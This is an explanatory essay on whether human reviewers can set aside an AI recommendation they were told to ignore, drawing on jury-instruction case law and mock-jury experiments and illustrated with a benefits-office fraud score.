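# Can human overseers disregard an AI recommendation they were told to ignore?

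## What it means to disregard a recommendation

Human oversight of AI usually means that a system recommends a decision about something such as a benefit claim, a loan application or a medical scan, and a person sees the recommendation before formally deciding. This arrangement is called an advisory-only design, and the overseer is the person who must review, approve or replace the recommended decision. How well the design works as a safeguard depends partly on whether overseers can disregard a recommendation after seeing it. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard an output. Courts have long asked jurors to disregard evidence they should not have heard, and psychologists have tested since the 1950s whether jurors can do it.

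Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office opens a claim for disability support. The file begins with a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and the recommendation "deny". She reads the medical letters and bank statements, and notices a gap in the claimant's address history. An hour later, the technical team tells her that the system had merged this claimant's record with someone else's, so the score is worthless and she should ignore it and decide from the documents. She is willing to do that. But she already half believed the claim was fraudulent when she read about the address gap, and she cannot know what she would have made of it otherwise.

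The technical team has given her an instruction to disregard, which is an order to decide as if she had never seen a piece of information. Her decision should be the same as it would have been without the score, even if she still remembers the number 87.

### Disregarding, limiting and overriding

In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), the legal scholar David Sklansky distinguishes two kinds of instruction that judges give to juries. An instruction to disregard tells jurors to ignore a piece of evidence. A limiting instruction tells them not to draw a certain inference from it but lets them use it in other ways. For example, a judge may let jurors hear a statement that a witness made outside court but forbid them to treat it as proof that the statement is true.

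A benefits office gives a limiting instruction when it lets reviewers use a fraud score to decide which files to open first but not who gets paid.

Overriding is different from either. An overseer who overrides a recommendation has weighed it against the rest of the file and rejected it on the merits. She may give it as much weight as it deserves. A record of overrides is weak evidence that reviewers can think independently of the machine, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose the AI recommends 12 hours of home care a week for a claimant. The reviewer finds this too low and grants 16, but she would have granted 20 if she had never seen the recommendation. The log shows an override, even though the AI's figure reduced the award by four hours.

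Overseers can be told to disregard a recommendation, or to limit their use of it, in several ordinary situations. Engineers find a fault in one output, as in the case above. An agency withdraws a whole model while its reviewers are still working on files that contain the old scores. A claimant appeals, and the officer who must decide afresh finds the first decision and the score in the file. In other cases, the rules allow a score to be used for only one purpose.

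The reason for the order varies, and it may matter. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) divides the rules on inadmissible evidence, which is information the law bars from a decision, into two kinds. Some rules exclude information because the decision will be more accurate without it. Others exclude information that may well be true in order to serve a policy, such as protecting the privacy of talks between lawyer and client or the freedom to make a settlement offer. A score computed from the wrong person's record belongs with the unreliable evidence. If a score predicts well but draws on data the agency had no right to use, it belongs with the evidence excluded for policy reasons, and the reviewer has to ignore something she has good grounds to believe.

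### What courts presume

American law presumes that jurors follow judges' instructions. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court called this an "almost invariable assumption of the law". The Court described the rule as pragmatic, based less on certainty that it is true than on its being a reasonable compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant. Wistrich and colleagues document that courts also presume that judges who sit without a jury disregard inadmissible evidence, although these judges often have to look at the evidence to rule it out. Overseers of AI, likewise, have often already seen the recommendation they are told to ignore.

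Lawyers have doubted the presumption for about as long as they have relied on it. The line they quote most comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949). Jackson agreed that the conviction had to be reversed, but wrote separately, joined by two colleagues, to criticize the law of conspiracy. He observed that jurors in a conspiracy trial hear a jumble of things that other people did and said, much of it admissible only if the conspiracy existed, which is what the prosecution has to prove. He called the idea that a judge's instructions could cure the resulting prejudice a naive assumption that "all practicing lawyers know to be unmitigated fiction". He based this on professional experience and offered no measurements.

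In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that jurors could not be relied on to disregard one kind of evidence. The government had tried George Bruton and William Evans together for an armed postal robbery. A postal inspector told the jury that Evans had confessed and had named Bruton as his partner. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jurors to weigh the confession against Evans but disregard it when deciding Bruton's guilt. They convicted both men. The Supreme Court reversed Bruton's conviction and overruled its own 1957 decision, which had trusted jurors to follow this kind of instruction. Justice Brennan's majority opinion conceded that jurors can and will follow instructions to disregard evidence in many cases. But it held that in some settings the risk that they will fail is so great, and the consequences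 for the defendant so serious, that the law cannot ignore it.

Brennan also quoted an argument by Roger Traynor, the chief justice of California, that limited use may be harder than full disregard. Jurors who decide that the police forced a confession can drop it from the case, but jurors in a joint trial have to consider a co-defendant's confession when judging him and ignore it when judging the other man. They cannot conclude that A committed the crime with B without also thinking that B committed it with A. The argument also applies to the office that uses fraud scores only to order its queue. The reviewer must open a file early because of its score, then read it as if she had no reason for suspicion.

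Justice White's dissent in *Bruton* bears on AI at least as closely as the majority opinion does. He argued that people often hear supposed facts and disregard them once they learn that the source is unreliable, and that responsible judgement would be impossible if they couldn't. He accepted that jurors may fail to put aside a defendant's own forced confession, because it is powerful evidence and the law excludes it for reasons unrelated to its truth. But he thought jurors could more easily disregard a co-defendant's accusation, because they can understand that he has an obvious motive to shift the blame. On White's view, then, our benefits reviewer, who knows that the score is unreliable, has an easier task than a reviewer who must ignore an accurate score for reasons of policy.

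Later decisions have kept the exception small. In *Richardson* the confession did not mention the defendant and hurt her only once the jury combined it with her own testimony. The Court held that the instruction was enough, reasoning that a direct accusation is more vivid and harder to put out of mind than one that jurors must piece together. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Samia v. United States* (2023), three men were tried together for a contract killing. An agent recounted the confession of the driver, who said that "the other person" in the van had fired the shots. The Court held, six to three, that this neutral wording, together with a limiting instruction, satisfied the Constitution. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, listed other situations in which courts already trust jurors to limit their use of evidence. Jurors may hear of an earlier conviction when it affects only the length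 of the sentence, but must ignore it when deciding guilt. They may use a statement that the police took without the required warnings to judge whether the defendant is lying on the stand, but not as evidence of the crime. He wrote that abandoning the presumption would unsettle much of the law of evidence. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought it obvious that the jurors would know who "the other person" was.

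A recommendation to deny a named claimant looks more like the direct accusation in *Bruton* than the indirect one in *Richardson*. White was confident that jurors could disregard a codefendant's confession because they would suspect a self-serving motive, but a reviewer has no such motive to suspect in software. This is an argument from analogy, though, and the cases contain almost no evidence of what jurors do. The *Bruton* majority admitted that nobody could determine whether the jury had ignored Evans's words. White replied that nothing learned since 1957 showed juries to be less reliable than the Court had supposed then. In a footnote, the majority cited a 1959 report on jury research at the University of Chicago, part of the experimental work on mock juries.

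### Three groups and a ratio

A single jury, or a single reviewer, cannot settle the matter, because nobody can see what the same people would have decided without the information. Groups can. The researcher takes one case file, assigns people to groups at random, and compares three results:

- U, the result among people who never see the information (unexposed);
- E, the result among people who see it and receive no instruction (exposed);
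- D, the result among people who see it and receive an order to disregard it.

Residual influence is the share of the information's effect that survives the instruction:

residual influence = (D − U) / (E − U)

In a hypothetical experiment with the benefits file, 40% of reviewers who never see the fraud score deny the claim. The denial rate is 60% among those who see the score and get no further instruction, and 55% among those who see it and are then told to ignore it. The score therefore raises the denial rate by 20 percentage points without the instruction and by 15 with it. The instruction removes a quarter of the effect, leaving a residual influence of 15/20, or 0.75.

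Other values of D, with U at 40% and E at 60%, would read as follows.

| Denials among those told to disregard (D) | Residual influence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | Full success |
| 55% | 0.75 | A quarter of the effect gone |
| 60% | 1 | No success |
| 65% | 1.25 | Backfire: the instruction made the score more influential |
| 35% | −0.25 | Overcorrection: reviewers went past the decision they would have made without the score |

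A negative value is no better than a positive one of the same size, because reviewers who approve doubtful claims to prove that the AI has not swayed them are still letting it affect their decisions.

Many experiments lack one of the three groups, which can reverse their conclusion. In the invented example, a researcher without group E would see 55% against 40% and report that the instruction failed. A researcher without group U would see 55% against 60% and might report that it helped. Sklansky criticizes some research on mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a trial and give a verdict, for this omission. Comparing instructed jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence, he writes, is like testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. That comparison is a sensible test of whether the drug works perfectly, but it can't reliably show whether the drug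 has any effect.

He also warns against reading "no statistically significant effect" as "no effect". In the example above, with 100 reviewers in each group, the 15-point gap between D and U would just pass the usual test of significance, while the 5-point gap between D and E would fall far short. A careless researcher would report that the score biased reviewers and that the instruction did nothing, although the best estimate is that the instruction removed a quarter of the bias. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points would require about 1,500 people in each group.

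The ratio becomes useless when E and U hardly differ. If 40% of unexposed reviewers deny the claim and 42% of exposed ones do, a single percentage point in D moves residual influence by 0.5, and chance alone could make the instruction appear to backfire badly or work perfectly. An experiment has to show that the information influenced reviewers before it can show that an instruction removed its influence. The same problem arises if a researcher pools files where the AI recommended denial with files where it recommended approval, since the two effects cancel.

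The ratio works for limiting instructions when the permitted use cannot alter the decision under study, as with a score that may only be used to order the queue. But jurors may be allowed to use an old conviction to judge whether the defendant is a truthful witness. The conviction can then properly change some verdicts, so a residual influence above 0 does not prove that the jurors disobeyed.

What researchers ask also matters. Sklansky objects to studies in which researchers ask mock jurors whether they believe the defendant is guilty rather than how they would vote. A juror can obey the judge and still privately think the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a reviewer can approve a claim she still finds suspicious.

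Wistrich and colleagues describe a published experiment that has all three groups and a story close to that of the benefits office. The psychologists Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt (1994) had students rate how nice a teaching assistant was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Students who heard nothing bad about her gave an average of 9.33. Those who heard something unflattering from a confederate of the researchers gave 6.58. When the confederate added that she probably should not have said it, the average was 6.71, a residual influence of 0.95. When she said instead that she had been thinking of somebody else, the average was 8.09, a residual influence of 0.45. White was right, at least here, that people discount information more readily when they learn it is false, but nearly half of the effect remained. The students were rating a person's niceness with nothing at stake, which is quite different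 from deciding a claim.

### Anchoring and weight of advice

In research on judgement, anchoring means that a number or answer a person has seen pulls their later judgement towards it. The reviewer who would have granted 20 hours of care, but granted 16 after seeing a recommendation of 12, shows anchoring.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice:

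weight of advice = (final − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer estimates 20 hours, sees the AI's figure of 12, and settles on 18. She moved 2 of the 8 hours between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the advice in full. The weight is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

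Giving the AI's figure a weight of 0.25 rather than zero counts against the reviewer only if she was supposed to ignore it. If she was free to use it and the AI estimates care needs better than she does, she should have moved further toward it. Even if she was told to ignore it, she might have come down to 18 hours because she read the file a second time. Testing for this requires a comparison group of reviewers who make two estimates without seeing any advice in between.

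The measure also needs the reviewer's first estimate, made before seeing the score, and an office that prints the score at the top of the file never collects one. Such an office can learn how the score affected its reviewers' decisions only by comparing them with decisions on the same files from people who have not seen the AI output. Review by these people is called blind review, and in an experiment they are group U.

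## Mock-jury experiments on instructions to disregard

The Chicago report that the *Bruton* majority cited contains the best-known result in this field. In the 1950s, researchers on the University of Chicago Jury Project ran simulated trials of a car accident case and asked mock juries to set the damages. The inadmissible evidence was the defendant's liability insurance, which American courts keep from jurors who are deciding whether he drove carelessly. Tanford (1990), in *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions*, gives the average award in each of three groups. It was $33,000 where jurors heard no evidence of insurance, $37,000 where they heard of it, and $46,000 where the judge told them to disregard it. The residual influence is

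(46,000 − 33,000) / (37,000 − 33,000) = 3.25

A mere mention of insurance cost the defendant $4,000. A mention followed by an instruction to ignore it cost him $13,000.

This famous result has little evidence behind it. In *The University of Chicago Jury Project*, Broeder (1959) surveyed the whole project, from hung juries to regional differences in damages, and called its findings tentative. Broeder added that most of the work belonged to other people and that some errors in reporting it were inevitable. Tanford repeats the three averages without saying how many juries produced them or how much their awards varied. The residual influence ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the averages, because its denominator is only $4,000. If the middle group had averaged $41,000, the ratio would be about 1.6, and at $34,000 it would be 13.

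The third group heard a lawyer's objection before the instruction, while the second group heard neither. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) recount in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* that Broeder blamed the "fuss" of objecting for the higher awards. The extra $9,000 may therefore come from the objection, the instruction or both.

Insurance is also an unusual topic to test, because jurors think about it unprompted. Sklansky reports that researchers who reviewed videotaped deliberations from 50 civil trials in Arizona found that jurors often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it. Instructions to ignore it seemed to work only partly. A reviewer who knows that every file has a fraud score, but cannot see this claimant's, might likewise guess at the score.

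### What 48 studies show together

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants in a meta-analysis, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, and ran 175 statistical tests. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward conviction if it hurt the defendant and toward acquittal if it helped him. Instructions to disregard the evidence did not eliminate the effect in either direction, and Steblay and colleagues described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

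Effect sizes in the meta-analysis ranged from small to large across studies, according to Sandberg and colleagues, who consulted it when planning the size of their own experiment. Part of the variation depended on whether the judge gave a reason for excluding the evidence.

The pooled finding does not show how much bias the instruction removed, because it compares instructed jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence. If a small bias of 5 percentage points remains, the instruction may have removed three quarters of a 20-point effect, or it may have removed nothing from a 5-point effect.

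Steblay and colleagues also looked at evidence that a lawyer objects to but the judge allows, so the jury may use it freely. They found that the objection and ruling accentuate the evidence and have a significant effect on verdicts. Something similar happens in offices that use AI when a reviewer questions a fraud score and the technical team checks it and says it is fine. If reviewers behave like mock jurors, the score may then count for more than if nobody had questioned it. That would be reasonable if the check was thorough, but a mistake if the team only confirmed that the software had run normally.

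### Strong evidence and weak evidence

In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) ran online experiments with 1,432 Americans. Participants listened to a roughly five-minute recording about the case of Jason Wells, whom prosecutors accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Six pieces of evidence pointed toward guilt and six away from it. Some participants also heard about an unauthorized wiretap on which Wells admitted taking the money.

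The odds that Engel and colleagues report imply that 56% of people who knew nothing of the wiretap voted guilty, compared with 94% of people who heard about it. Among those who heard about it and were then told by the judge to disregard it, 82% voted guilty. The instruction removed about 12 points of the 38-point difference, leaving a residual influence of 0.69. However, Engel and colleagues recruited the three groups at different times and drew the second and third from pools of Democrats and Republicans. They did not randomly assign people to the groups, so some of the differences may reflect who took part.

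Engel and colleagues originally set out to reduce the bias from a defendant's criminal past, not to study wiretaps, but they could not produce that bias. They tried five versions of the evidence, varying whether it came from a coworker or a police officer and how close the past offences were to the present charge. Guilty verdicts ranged from 47% to 61%, compared with 56% without the evidence, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

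Sandberg and colleagues gave 624 people a written murder case in which the defendant had shot a man in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. They had the same problem, because an old conviction, which the law excluded, barely changed the verdicts.

| Experiment and evidence | Unexposed (U) | Exposed (E) | Told to disregard (D) | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Jury Project, insurance (average award) | $33,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 | 3.25 |
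| Engel and colleagues, wiretapped admission (guilty votes) | 56% | 94% | 82% | 0.69 |
| Engel and colleagues, coworker mentions a conviction (guilty votes) | 56% | 53% | 45% | About 3.2, but E and U do not reliably differ |
| Sandberg and colleagues, old conviction (guilty votes) | 43.5% | 44.7% | 46.5% | 2.5, but E and U do not reliably differ |

The third row has nearly the same ratio as the Chicago experiment, although the jurors told to disregard the conviction were the least likely to convict. The ratio is high only because the evidence happened to lower convictions by 3 points and the instruction happened to lower them further. Sandberg and colleagues read their result as more proof that instructions don't protect defendants, but they admit that the weakness of the evidence could explain it. The weakness of the evidence is the safer explanation, because the old conviction added only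 1.2 percentage points, so the instruction had almost nothing to remove.

A meta-analysis averages over both kinds of evidence, so the "small" remaining effect in Steblay and colleagues is compatible with a 26-point remaining effect when the evidence is a confession. A recommendation to deny a claim resembles a confession in that it directly answers the question the reviewer has to decide. Whether she gives it similar weight depends on how much she trusts the system.

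### When the instruction backfires

Sklansky lists 33 published experiments in which mock jurors were told to disregard evidence or given a limiting instruction. According to Sklansky's short summaries, the instruction or the ruling backfired in five experiments. In ten others, it had no detectable effect or jurors violated it. In 15, jurors obeyed it fully, partly or under some conditions, and the remaining three fit none of these groups. This tally weights small and large studies equally, but it does show that backfire is uncommon.

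The Chicago experiment is one of the five. Another is by Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery (1977), whose mock jurors heard a police officer describe what he had seen on a stakeout. The jurors ignored the testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but used it when he also admonished them to disregard it. Sandberg and colleagues cite research showing that jurors resist most when the admonition is strong, which psychologists attribute to reactance, the urge to defend a freedom that is being taken away. But the judge gave a peculiar reason for excluding the testimony, which was that the stakeout did not "legally extend" to anything the officer had observed about the defendant. Jurors who thought this made no sense may have resisted the reason as much as the order to disregard the testimony.

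John Reinard and Rodney Reynolds (1978) found that sensational testimony biased verdicts only if a lawyer objected to it or the judge ruled it inadmissible. They did not report the wording of the instruction. In a 1987 study by Sarah Tanford and Michele Cox, the judge in a civil case told jurors to consider an earlier conviction only when judging credibility. This limiting instruction drew attention to the conviction. Jurors also failed to follow limiting instructions in the pair's 1988 study, but Sklansky does not mention a backfire when summarizing it. In Russell Clark's 1994 study, a dissenting juror brought up inadmissible evidence, and the judge's instruction to ignore it only drew attention to it.

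An experiment by Kerri Pickel (1995) belongs with these five, although the problem in hers was the judge's legal explanation. Her mock jurors disregarded hearsay, a report of what someone said outside court, whether or not the judge explained the law. They also disregarded an earlier conviction when the judge simply told them to, but not when he added the legal explanation.

Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) compared neutral and unusual evidence in two experiments. Mock jurors ignored the neutral evidence, but after hearing the unusual evidence they leaned further toward conviction than jurors in the control condition did, despite the judge's ruling. This is a failure to disregard rather than a backfire, and it suggests that evidence that stands out is harder to set aside.

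Backfire is therefore an exception, and the studies hint at when it occurs. The evidence had no effect in Reinard and Reynolds's work, and little in Chicago, until someone in the courtroom made an issue of it. An objection or admonition can make jurors notice a remark they might have let pass, or lead them to think it must matter. Strong evidence leaves little room for backfire. In the wiretap case, 94% already voted guilty, so even if everyone had done so after the instruction, residual influence would have been only about 1.16.

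These five experiments differ too much to establish a rule. Sklansky notes that almost none of the results in his list has been replicated, partly because researchers seldom repeat a design exactly. When they have come close, the results have often differed. Still, the pattern gives an agency reason to be careful when it withdraws a faulty score. If most reviewers never opened the side panel that showed the score, a notice telling all of them to ignore it could draw their attention to it, as the objection did in Chicago. The notice would hardly make the score more conspicuous if it already stood in large type at the top of each file.

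### Jurors who comply and jurors who go too far

An instruction to disregard worked most clearly in a London School of Economics study by W. R. Cornish and A. P. Sealy (1973). They used two fictional trials, one for rape and one for theft, and let some mock jurors learn that the defendant had an earlier conviction. Learning this made a guilty verdict more likely only if the earlier offence was similar to the present one. An instruction to disregard the conviction reduced that effect to about zero in both trials.

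Later writers have often described these findings differently. Sklansky found that some report the instruction worked in the rape case but not in the theft case, others say it reduced the bias slightly, and others say it had no effect. He suggests that scholars, like jurors, fit new evidence to the story they already believe.

Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed a videotaped trial to 288 mock jurors. The jurors followed the instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence when the evidence favoured the prosecution but not when it favoured the defence. One plausible explanation is that they did not want to convict someone after hearing a reason to acquit him. If overseers think similarly, a reviewer may find it easier to ignore a faulty score that favours denying benefits than one that favours granting them.

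A few studies point to overcorrection. Jonathan Freedman and colleagues (1998) found that pretrial news coverage did not raise conviction rates by itself, but slightly lowered them when jurors were told to disregard it. Engel and colleagues saw something similar with the earlier conviction. When one version of their instruction told jurors that disregarding information is hard and asked them to make an effort, about 40% voted guilty, compared with 56% of jurors who never heard of the conviction. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

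Overcorrection is more acceptable in a criminal court, where the law prefers a wrongful acquittal to a wrongful conviction. For an overseer, neither kind of error is always preferable. A doctor who overcorrects for a withdrawn AI reading may miss a tumour if the reading was "cancer", or order a needless biopsy if it was "clear".

### What deliberation changes

Most of these experiments ask individuals for a verdict, although real jurors deliberate first. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer (1994) compared mock jurors who did and did not deliberate, all of whom the judge had told to disregard police testimony. The instruction appeared wholly effective among those who deliberated and only partly effective among the rest. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts but not their private beliefs about the defendant, so they apparently complied with the instruction without being persuaded by it.

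Thomas Carretta and Richard Moreland (1983) found that an instruction to disregard an inadmissible wiretap reduced mock jurors' use of it, especially after deliberation. Deliberation probably helps because jurors hold each other to the instruction. When someone brought up the wiretap, others reminded them to set it aside. A juror who wants to rely on such evidence has to say so in front of people who heard the same instruction, or find another argument.

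Evidence that deliberation helps jurors follow instructions to disregard is limited. Only four of the tests in the meta-analysis measured verdicts after deliberation, and Steblay and colleagues say only that these "suggest" a benefit. Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob (1976) studied mock juries' deliberations and found that an instruction limiting the use of an earlier conviction failed. Reid Hastie and colleagues (1983) watched mock juries that seemed to obey their instructions, but warned that people may behave unusually well when social scientists are observing them.

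Data from real juries give another reason for caution. Broeder describes interviews with more than 1,500 jurors from 213 criminal trials in Chicago and Brooklyn. Almost all of the juries began deliberations with a vote, which was unanimous in 30% of trials. Where the jurors split, the initial majority prevailed about 90% of the time. If inadmissible evidence has persuaded most jurors to convict before they deliberate, discussion will seldom change the verdict. Sklansky replies that jurors are most likely to change their minds in close cases. That is fair, but researchers deliberately write close cases for their experiments, so the benefit of deliberation they observe may be larger than in an average trial.

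An overseer of an AI system usually works alone. If deliberation has its effect because jurors must give reasons aloud to people who know the rule, adding a second reviewer to sign off will reproduce that effect only if the two reviewers discuss the file.

### Sklansky's defence

Sklansky thinks judges who doubt these instructions confuse forgetting evidence with not using it. These judges often say that if you throw a skunk into the jury box, you can't tell the jury not to smell it. Nobody can forget on command, and trying to forget tends to strengthen the memory. But the judge asks jurors only to leave the evidence out of their reasoning, and legal rules constantly require people to base a decision on some facts and not others. Sklansky also distinguishes whether the instructions work perfectly, which nobody should expect, from whether they work well enough to be worth giving.

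A more technical objection comes from the story model, the theory that jurors assemble the evidence into a narrative and interpret each item in light of it. Removing one item afterwards would not undo its effect on how they interpreted the others. In the benefits example, the score made the reviewer suspicious of the gap in the claimant's address history, and that suspicion could remain after she was told to ignore the score. Sklansky answers that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to revise them when an item is removed. This shows that the task is possible, but not that people do it well. The reviewer would have to notice that her suspicion came from the score.

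Sklansky also argues that the experiments understate what instructions can do. In a study by Edith Greene and Mary Dodge (1995), the judge in a bank robbery case told jurors to use the result of an earlier trial only to help identify the robber. A juror could follow that instruction exactly and still reason that a man who has robbed before probably did it again. Greene and Dodge nonetheless concluded that limiting instructions do not control the effect of a criminal record. Sklansky concedes that real judges sometimes give equally confusing instructions. This weakens his complaint, because a defendant depends on the instruction his jury actually hears.

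Publication bias may skew the results in the same direction. In most fields, journals favour studies that find an effect. Sklansky points out that most researchers here are looking for bias from the evidence, so a successful instruction looks like a null result. Many psychologists also enjoy showing that the law is wrong about human nature. Steblay and colleagues included some unpublished results and calculated how many missing null studies it would take to cancel out their findings. The numbers were large enough to suggest that the bias that remains after an instruction is real, but they do not measure how much selective publication may have exaggerated it.

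Sklansky reads the meta-analysis as support for his view that instructions reduce the influence of inadmissible evidence without eliminating it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a lesson for trial lawyers adapted from a court brief, quotes much the same passage from the meta-analysis to argue that limiting instructions cannot be relied on. It also quotes Sklansky's opening remark that everyone knows these instructions "do not work" as if that were his own opinion, although he sets out to refute it in his article.

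The evidence supports Sklansky's claim that instructions are not useless. The pooled comparison of instructed jurors with unexposed ones cannot establish this on its own, but the London result, the wiretap experiment and several studies of deliberation suggest that instructions reduce the influence of what jurors are told to disregard. Sklansky also claims that instructions may work adequately, meaning that the errors they leave do not add appreciably to the errors trials make anyway. This is hard to accept when the evidence to be disregarded is strong. In the wiretap experiment, 82% of instructed jurors voted guilty, compared with 56% without the recording. Sklansky grants that courts have some reason to distrust instructions about confessions.

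Instructions to disregard must also meet a higher standard when one system advises on many cases. Suppose an agency withdraws a model that had wrongly marked 10,000 claims for denial and tells its reviewers to ignore the scores. If the remaining influence raises the denial rate by only 5 percentage points, 500 more people lose their claims. These errors would all harm claimants, whereas jurors' ordinary errors harm both sides and partly offset each other across trials.

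### Limits of the method

Devine and colleagues report in *Jury Decision Making* that the researchers in Chicago began with real juries, audiotaping several deliberations in a federal court in 1955. The recordings caused an outcry, and federal authorities and most states closed their jury rooms to outsiders. The project then turned to mock juries, and almost everything known about instructions to disregard comes from experiments with volunteers.

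Some apparent failures to disregard information in these experiments may be failures to pay attention, which are easier to fix. The trials are short, and participants in the four-group experiment by Sandberg and colleagues spent an average of 8.4 minutes on a murder case. The survey required them to stay on each page for a minimum time but had no attention checks. One participant reported having a reasonable doubt but considered the defendant guilty because the victim had died. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, the judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors, and a quarter of them did not remember receiving it.

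Lawyers often dismiss mock-jury research because the verdicts don't send anyone to prison. Sklansky is less worried, because comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. The choice of cases may matter more. Researchers usually write cases that divide opinion about evenly, which gives one extra piece of evidence the best chance of changing the verdict. When the other evidence strongly favors one side, the same extra evidence and the same imperfect instruction would change fewer verdicts. Many of the files that overseers handle are similarly one-sided, so percentages from these experiments should not be applied to a whole caseload.

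A mock juror also encounters the inadmissible evidence only once, from a source with no track record. The benefits reviewer may have watched the same system score hundreds of claimants. If it was usually right, she has learned to rely on it before anyone tells her to ignore the score of 87.

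## Attempts to make the instruction work

In most mock-jury experiments, the judge tells jurors to disregard a piece of evidence and says little else. Some researchers have tried to strengthen the instruction by giving jurors a better reason to follow it, making them suspicious, warning them earlier or asking them for a promise. Several of these changes lowered convictions, but jurors can convict less often for reasons other than disregarding the evidence.

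### Giving jurors a reason

Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) tested whether it matters why the judge excludes the evidence. *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Hougham, 2011) describes the design. Psychology students read a 23-paragraph summary of a murder trial and turned a dial after each paragraph to show whether it made the defendant seem guilty or innocent. A control group read only weak circumstantial evidence. Three other groups also read that the defendant had confessed on a wiretap from an unrelated case. The judge admitted the wiretap for one group, excluded it as unreliable for another, and excluded it for the third because the police had obtained it illegally.

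Jurors who heard that the wiretap was unreliable convicted at the same rate as the control group, 24%, so the residual influence was 0. Jurors who heard that it was illegal convicted more often. They also leaned further toward guilt on the dial as they read the evidence that came after the wiretap, but they did not later say that the wiretap had swayed them. The benefits reviewer could similarly treat the address gap as a sign of fraud because of the score, then report that she based her decision on the gap.

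Kassin and Sommers proposed that jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so they use any information that seems reliable and relevant, even if the rules of evidence exclude it. On this account, jurors would use an illegal recording unless it seemed unreliable.

The experiment is weaker evidence that jurors can disregard a recording when told to than the matching 24% figures suggest. A juror who learns that a recording is unreliable has a reason to give it little weight even if the judge allows it. Kassin and Sommers had no group that was told the wiretap was unreliable but remained free to use it, so the order to disregard it may have added nothing.

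Later studies mostly agree that the reason given for disregarding evidence matters. Mallard and Perkins (2005) found that mock jurors could ignore unreliable testimony whether or not the same witness also gave admissible testimony. This suggests that overseers may be able to ignore one faulty score while they keep using the system that produced it. Steblay and colleagues, quoted in the trial lawyers' lesson *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, report that instructions were less successful when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained.

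A legal explanation can also fail. In Pickel's 1995 experiments, jurors disregarded an earlier conviction only if the judge did not explain the law. Pickel's jurors had less trouble disregarding hearsay, a form of unreliable evidence, and Hougham counts this as partial support for Kassin and Sommers. But Kassin and Sommers pointed out that the hearsay and the conviction were tested in separate experiments, so something else may explain the difference.

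Hougham's own experiment reproduced the effect only weakly. In it, 241 people whom a Staten Island court had just dismissed from jury service read a murder case in which an expert matched a hair under the victim's fingernail to the defendant. When the judge excluded the match as unreliable, jurors rated the expert's credibility at 5.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 when the judge excluded it on procedural grounds. The two groups' ratings of the defendant's guilt did not reliably differ. The jurors in the "unreliable" group had also read the expert's admission that hair matching is wrong about 12% of the time, which is a good reason to doubt him whatever the judge ruled.

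### Making jurors suspicious

In two experiments summarized by Sandberg and colleagues, Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) gave jurors a reason to distrust whoever had brought them the information. In one, participants saw incriminating pretrial news coverage and then an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the newspapers' motives for printing it. In the other, the defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives while objecting to inadmissible testimony.

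Hougham describes the four groups in the courtroom experiment. The first never heard the hearsay testimony, the second heard it without objection, and the third heard it followed by an objection and an ordinary instruction to disregard it. The fourth group also heard it, but the defence lawyer then accused the prosecutor of deliberately asking a question whose answer he knew was inadmissible. The judge told these jurors to disregard the answer and added that lawyers sometimes use such evidence to manipulate juries. The fourth group's verdicts were similar to the first group's, and its members rated the testimony as less likely to be true than the second and third groups did.

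The truth ratings suggest that suspicion works much as unreliability does, by making the information less believable. They are not conclusive, because distrust of the prosecutor could have separately lowered convictions and offset any influence the testimony still had.

This remedy is also hard to use in a real court. Sandberg and colleagues note that a judge who questions one side's motives gives that side grounds for an appeal, so the suspicion would have to come from a lawyer. In the experiment, both the lawyer and the judge raised it, so it is unclear whether the lawyer's accusation alone would have been enough. In a benefits office, reviewers might instead suspect a vendor that earns more when its software flags more claims, but they would have little reason to suspect a score that is wrong because of a clerical error.

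### Warning jurors in advance

Judges usually tell jurors to disregard evidence after they have heard it and begun to connect it with the other evidence. An earlier warning might help jurors keep the pieces separate. Schul (1992) tested this idea by giving people eight pieces of information about a fictional person, some of which they later had to ignore. A warning at the start did not help by itself, and people who received it did slightly worse than those who received none. They did better only when they were also reminded partway through by a bizarre description that was obviously invalid.

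In a mock trial, Paglia and Schuller (1998) gave jurors an instruction about hearsay right after the testimony, at the end of the trial, or at both points. Neither the timing nor the type of instruction changed the verdicts. However, the defendant had an alibi and the case against him was weak, so the hearsay may have had little influence for an instruction to remove.

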